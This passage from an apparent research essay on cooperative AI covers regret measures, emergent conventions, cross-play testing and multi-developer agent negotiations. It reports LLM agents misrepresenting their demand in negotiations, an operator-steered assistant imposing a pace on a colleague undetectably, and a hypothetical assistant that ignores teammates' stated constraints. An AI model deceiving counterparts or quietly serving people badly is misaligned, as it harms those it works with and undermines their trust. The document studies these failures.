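Replacing external regret with policy regret would not by itself repair the definition of a socially intelligent population, because no learner can keep policy regret small against every partner. Policy regret is also much harder to measure, because it depends on how the partner would have reacted to different play. A researcher can calculate external regret from a record of play, which is one reason the studies of bidders use it.

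A compromise would be to require low policy regret between members, and low external regret only against partners who behave in ways that no member would. People who cooperate until somebody defects, and then look after themselves, could meet this standard. It wouldn't solve the newcomer's problem, however, because the population in the wishing game with a secret ten-move code also meets it, and a newcomer who doesn't know the code still fails there. Members of that population earn at least 0.99 out of a possible 1 with each other, so no alternative could gain them more than 0.01, and they never have external regret against anyone.

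Reciprocity can also create difficulties for newcomers. In a 2020 draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché built agents that try to maximise the two players' total payoff and punish partners who don't. Two of these agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but when one was paired with an ordinary learner, it punished the learner's defections and both ended up defecting. The ordinary learner was not hostile, but it did not treat the punishment as a response to its own behaviour.

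### Do agents cooperate well with their own kind?

Compatibility is easy to satisfy in the prisoner's dilemma, where even constant defection meets it, but harder in games with several efficient outcomes. People do not always achieve it. In the experiments by Crandall and colleagues, pairs of people had trouble cooperating until they could send each other messages.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, showed how agents can bargain well with partners trained like themselves and badly with others. Their simplest example is an uneven version of the battle of the sexes game. If both players choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. Otherwise they get nothing. Both choosing B gives the larger total, but both choosing S is fairer. If an agent trained to maximise the total plays with one trained to avoid inequality,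 each can insist on its own solution, leaving both with nothing.

The same problem occurred in a game where two players move around a grid and collect coins. A score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means complete failure. Two independently trained agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. When one of them was paired with an agent that took inequality into account, the pair scored 0.12. Making the second agent accept either standard raised this to 0.69. However, an agent that accepts either standard ends up with the one its partner prefers if that partner accepts only one.

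The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, so they failed for a different reason than the newcomer in the wishing game did. Consistency would have helped them. In the uneven battle of the sexes, the player who insists on B could gain 2 per round by giving in, and the one who insists on S could gain 1, so two consistent agents can't stay deadlocked for long, although consistency doesn't determine which of them gives in.

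Language models have had similar trouble. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had models play short repeated games with each other, with simple programmed strategies and with people. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but in the battle of the sexes it failed to take turns with a partner that alternated. It did better, including with people, when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

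Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, cite that failure as an early sign that better reasoning need not lead to better coordination, and they report a similar pattern in their own experiments. They put language models in groups of three or four, where each agent decided every round whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Across 43 runs, demand exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. If the agents had decided by tossing suitably weighted coins, demand would have exceeded capacity in only about 26% or 31% of rounds, depending on the group.

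The coin-toss comparison is harsher than it looks, because the agents' payoffs did not reward them for protecting the resource. An agent scored a point for using it when there was room, but also for staying away when there wasn't. With three agents and room for one, each agent uses the resource half the time in the equilibrium where all behave alike, so demand exceeds capacity in 50% of rounds. With four agents and room for two, demand exceeds capacity in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested players who randomise. Only the larger models did clearly worse, and Mori and Johnson note that they did not fully control the comparison between model sizes.

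*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on copies of one model. It tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-round games. The players couldn't communicate but knew that they were all the same model. A score of 1 means the best joint payoff, 0 the worst equilibrium in which the players behave alike, and −1 the worst outcome.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public-goods games and the battle of the sexes. In the researchers' example of the battle of the sexes, the players get 3 and 2 if they match and nothing otherwise. A score in Luna's range would mean they match 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium. Gemma 4 e4B, a small open model, scored −0.88 in the battle of the sexes, which would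 mean matching about 6% of the time.

Several small models also did very badly in games where the players have to choose different actions. Two copies that reason in the same way tend to make the same choice, which makes it hard for them to choose different actions. Mori and Johnson give the same explanation for overloads, in which agents with similar reasoning all decide to use a shared resource at once.

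A single round is a harder test than the model's repeated game, where two copies that fail to match at first could still settle on an outcome later. But the test is too easy in another way, because the players know they are identical and members of a real population may not be. In the November 2026 coordination studies, results for different models ranged from very poor to very good even when the models shared a single reward.

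### Do groups form arbitrary conventions?

The newcomer's difficulty depends on groups settling on different conventions for no particular reason. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) observed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They repeatedly paired language-model agents from a group of 24. Both agents in a pair picked a name from a short list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Although each agent remembered only its own most recent games and didn't know it belonged to a larger group, the whole group came to use the same name.

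The groups settled on some names more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference for those names at the start. A newcomer built on the same model might therefore be able to predict the winning name by simulating the group.

Centola and Baronchelli ran a similar experiment with people in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015). Pairs of participants met online and earned a reward if they gave the same name to a picture of a face. They saw only what their own partners chose. The groups had 24 to 96 members, and the researchers controlled who could meet whom. One name took over the whole group when anyone could meet anyone, but different names survived in different parts of the network when people met only a fixed set of neighbours.

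The second result casts doubt on the assumption that any two members of a population are compatible. A hospital's surgeons may all cooperate well with their usual colleagues but misunderstand surgeons from other departments. A newcomer that learned from recordings of one department could then fail in another. Treating each department as a separate population would restore compatibility, but the newcomer would have to know which surgeons belong to which population.

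In both experiments, players had common payoffs and nothing private to communicate. The experiments show that groups easily form arbitrary conventions, but not that they form handshakes that reveal what each member wants. There is much less evidence for such handshakes.

### Which assumptions hold up best?

For people, arbitrary conventions are the best-supported part of the model and consistency is the most idealised. Assuming consistency might be an acceptable approximation when people lose 10–20%, as is typical, but not when players in a weak position lose more than 50%. People also have good reason to accept external regret when cooperation depends on reciprocity. Compatibility is between the two, plausible for colleagues who know each other or can talk but doubtful for strangers who can't talk.

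For AI systems, the compatibility assumption is best supported among copies of the same strong model and least realistic among agents from different developers whose goals conflict. It is uncertain whether off-the-shelf language models are consistent, but a developer can build consistency into an agent without anyone else's help. Compatibility also depends on how everyone else's agents behave, so no developer can ensure it alone.

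## What follows for deploying agents alongside people and other AI systems?

Developers can't make other people's agents compatible with their own, but they can test how well their own agent cooperates with those agents. The theorems show that when payoffs are private, passing such tests with any number of populations doesn't guarantee success with the next. But most failures in experiments so far have simpler causes than secret conventions or hidden preferences.

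### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that cooperate perfectly with copies of themselves can often fail when one member of the group is a different model. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players each started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, there was a known risk that all of them would lose everything they had kept. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

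The Gemini agents nearly always paid exactly their share, which left no margin for error. The Qwen agent usually paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. This hurt Qwen too. With 22 units left, it could have paid 2 and been sure of keeping 20. By not paying, it risked losing all 22, which left it with an average of 2.2 at a 90% risk and 19.8 even at a 10% risk. The theorems concern partners who look after their own payoffs, so they do not explain this failure. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 coped better with the same partner because they tended to pay more than they needed to.

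Gemini contributed the same 20 units even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lower its payoff, so its perfect record didn't come from weighing the risk, either. Testing a model among copies of itself can't distinguish fixed behavior like this from an ability to adapt.

Cross-play tests are more informative, but they have to measure the right thing. *ConventionPlay* (2026) records cross-play in a matrix, with one joint score for each pair of agents. That is enough when partners share a reward. When payoffs are private, the tester has to record each side's payoff separately. If the newcomer's job is to help, a useful measure is how much worse off partner j is with the newcomer than with a fellow member:

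$$\Delta_j=\frac1T\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\rho}\big[U_j(\pi)\big]-U_j(\text{newcomer})\Big).$$

Here U_j(π) is partner j's expected total payoff with an agent that plays π, and ρ is the distribution of strategies in the population. Unlike altruistic regret, this measure counts the loss to a partner in Chicken who is used to taking turns and meets a newcomer who always dares.

Which partners to test an agent with depends on where it will work. *ConventionPlay* gives languages as an example of conventions. If an agent has practised with English speakers, a test with another English speaker shows whether it can handle a new person, but only a test with a French speaker shows whether it can handle a new convention. A developer whose assistant will work in one hospital can test it with surgeons there who did not contribute training data. A developer who plans to sell it to other hospitals should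 test it in hospitals that contributed no training data.

Testing takes far less data than learning. With 1,000 randomly chosen partners and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average altruistic regret in the test has a 99% chance of being within about 0.05 of the population's true average. The general bound for imitating even a five-stage opening required millions of recordings. But each test requires a full working relationship with a real partner, and an average can hide a minority that the agent serves badly. If 1% of surgeons follow an unusual convention, there is a 5% chance that 300 random test partners will include none of them.

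### Alice's team goes quiet

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* gives a hypothetical example of a failure that a short test would miss. Alice leads a team at a software firm and spends time teaching an AI assistant to be considerate and give constructive feedback. Over several weeks, the assistant keeps sending terse updates when the team is under pressure and assigns work unfairly to colleagues who have told it about personal constraints. They stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant doesn't ask, and Alice eventually gives up on it.

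The colleagues are behaving rationally. Suppose that mentioning a constraint is worth 1 in a week when the assistant takes it into account and 0 when it doesn't, while staying quiet is always worth 0.2. After 20 weeks with an assistant that ignores constraints, staying quiet has earned 4 and speaking up would have earned nothing. If the developer then fixes the assistant, speaking up would need another five weeks to match the total from staying quiet. A colleague could stay quiet for all 25 weeks without any external regret. In practice it might take longer, because people who say nothing may never find out that the assistant now takes constraints into account. Meanwhile, a developer who counts complaints would think the assistant had improved.

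The example shows two gaps in training data. Recordings of conversations tend to be short, so they rarely show how people behave after correcting the same mistake many times. And recordings of people working with each other may contain too few cases where colleagues have stopped explaining what they need for an assistant to learn how to respond.

Imitate-then-commit reduces the first problem because the newcomer copies only an opening. But the recordings have to start at the beginning of a working relationship. Messages between colleagues who have known each other for years don't show how they learned what each other wanted, which is the part the newcomer needs.

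A second, harder problem is that people usually know when they are dealing with an AI, and they may treat it differently starting with the first message. In the model, a partner's strategy depends only on its type and the actions so far, so a newcomer who acts like a member gets the same response as a member. People might still be consistent when they deal with an AI, but recordings of human pairs would no longer show how they treat it, and the theorem's bound on imitation errors would not apply.

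Developers therefore also need recordings of people working with AI assistants, including relationships that went badly. They shouldn't simply train the assistant to copy the recorded behavior, because many of the pairs may have cooperated as poorly as Alice's team and its assistant. The recordings are more useful for learning how people react to an assistant's mistakes, but they will go out of date as people get used to new versions.

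### Steering people

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues want the newcomer to "coerce" its partner for the partner's own good, but nobody asks for the partner's consent. For example, a surgeon who disliked the pace the assistant had settled on could only adapt to it.

The theorem doesn't require secrecy, so an assistant could explain what it has inferred, say how it plans to work and change its plan on request. Changing the plan would lose the guarantee, which covers only a newcomer that never changes course. But a surgeon who knows what they want would ask for a change only to get a better result, so being able to ask should rarely hurt them.

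The ability to object matters because assistants can misjudge people even after asking them what they want. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them without checking back, making 186 deals in the market whose trades the company carried out. One employee ended up with a second copy of a snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but it apparently had no information about what he already owned.

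People may also fail to notice that an agent is serving them badly. Anthropic ran parallel markets and randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People rated the two models' deals equally fair, and of the 28 people assigned each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Satisfaction surveys are a weak check on whether an assistant has correctly inferred someone's interests.

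An operator can also use commitment for its own benefit. Suppose a hospital makes more money from shorter operations and sets its assistant, in the role of the experienced surgeon, to work at a Balanced pace every time. An inexperienced colleague's best reply is Balanced, which earns the colleague 6 per operation instead of the 7 each would get if both were Cautious. The colleague has no external regret. An assistant that had misjudged the colleague would behave the same way, so an auditor couldn't infer the operator's motive from a record of the assistant's actions. The auditor would need to know the colleague's payoffs to see the harm, and the operator's instructions to tell whether it was deliberate.

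### Agents from different developers

Agents from different developers can differ as much as agents from separate populations. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Four frontier models from Anthropic all had rates between 69% and 71.5%. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

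*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five developers in the same two games, in which agents earn rewards by eating apples. In one game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In the other, they grow back only if the agents leave enough on the trees. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results in both games when it played with copies of itself.

In the mixed group, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The group did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among its copies, and the agents that cleaned least gained most. In the orchard, Claude lost its advantage altogether. It had let apples grow back when it played with its copies, but gave this up when other agents took them first. "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile," it wrote in its notes. Claude's restraint failed because it helped only when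 the others held back too, not because the agents' goals were hidden, since every agent wanted apples. The experiment used only three random settings per game, and the agents couldn't talk.

Negotiations with private information are closer to the theorems. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a payment when only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. All 1,440 negotiations between leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba ended in agreement. Each pair of models captured more than 95% of the possible gains, before subtracting the cost of delay. The table shows what share of those gains each model got.

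| Model | Buying from its own copy | Buying from other developers' models | Selling to its own copy | Selling to other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 62% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 9% | 27% |

A company that tested Qwen3-Max only against other copies of the model would expect it to be an extremely good buyer. Much of that apparent strength came from how much Qwen3-Max concedes as a seller. Tests among copies correctly predicted that the agents would reach a deal, but not who would benefit from it.

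The operator's instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. In the negotiations between developers, buyers got 81% of the gains when the buyer was the more patient side and 46% when the seller was. Companies could therefore profit by telling their agents to act more patiently than their own losses from waiting justify. This is another form of commitment, made by an agent that serves only its own side.

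### What a shared protocol can solve

Developers are already building common ways for their agents to communicate. In June 2025, the Linux Foundation (2025) launched a project to develop Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google created. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations now back it, and companies use it in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Since March 2026, the protocol has supported signed cards, which let other agents verify an agent's identity.

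This largely solves the problem of recognition. Agents no longer need a secret opening to identify each other, and they can make requests in words instead of encoding them in their first two moves. In the wishing game with two announcement conventions, the partner could write that it wants A. But reliable identification makes it easier to exclude strangers. A population that helps only its own members could check signatures instead of using a ten-move code, and no newcomer could get in by guessing the code.

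A protocol can't make agents reveal what they want. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is written for "potentially opaque" systems, and one of its aims is to let agents work together without access to each other's internals, which protects trade secrets. Each agent has a card describing its abilities. A signature on the card proves who issued it, but not that its contents are true, and a description of an agent's abilities doesn't reveal its owner's preferences.

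Honesty can put an agent at a disadvantage in a negotiation. Liang and Xu classified agents' reasoning and found that buyers with high demand posed as buyers with low demand in about 14% of their turns on average. Buyers with low demand almost never posed as buyers with high demand, and often tried to prove that their demand really was low.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists truthful representation as an open question for markets run by agents. Its simulated market already had a common protocol for searching, exchanging messages, making offers and paying. Some models got customers close to the best possible result when the search tool showed them the three best matches. But the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as having a better product.

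Getting honest answers requires rules about how answers affect outcomes. Under a strategy-proof rule, for example, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested ways of pairing five agents on one side of a market with five on the other, and strategy-proof rules gave results closer to what their designers intended. A messaging protocol could carry the agents' reports, but somebody would still have to choose and enforce such a rule.

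### How rare is the worst case?

One could reply that the failures in the theorems are rare in practice because real agents have language, institutions and repeated contact. The 1,440 successful negotiations are the best evidence for this view, because the agents came from different developers, had conflicting interests and did not know everything about each other. Chirra and colleagues also found that programs written by different coding agents worked well together in games with a shared reward.

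Two other papers offer weaker support for the same conclusion. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers did about as well with drivers from other training runs as with copies of themselves, but all of them had learned by the same method. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams that mixed two language models in Hanabi. Their scores tended to fall between those of teams made up of only one of the models, and did not collapse as scores often do for agents trained by self-play.

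The point about language is the most convincing part of this reply, because a partner who can and will explain what it wants solves the newcomer's problem in the wishing game. But Liang and Xu's agents also knew the payoff formulas, there were only two possible levels of demand, and either side could reject a bad offer. An assistant joining a hospital would have far fewer of these advantages.

The evidence on institutions is mixed. Strategy-proof matching worked fairly well, but *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language models did worse than people in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both post prices. The models' trades did not reliably settle at the competitive price. Rules that work for people may therefore need new tests before AI agents use them.

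Repeated contact seems to promote cooperation more in people than in language models. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared 100 rounds against one fixed partner with 100 rounds against changing partners. People cooperated more with a fixed partner, while the models on average cooperated slightly less. The models generally cooperated more than people did in both conditions.

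Alice's team shared a language and an employer and had weeks of contact, but in the example none of this helped once her colleagues stopped talking to the assistant. An assistant could guard against this by continuing to ask what people want and showing them that their answers change what it does. In a wishing game of 1,000 stages, a partner who still answers would lose at most ten units if the assistant used ten stages to ask questions, compared with about 500 if it guessed.
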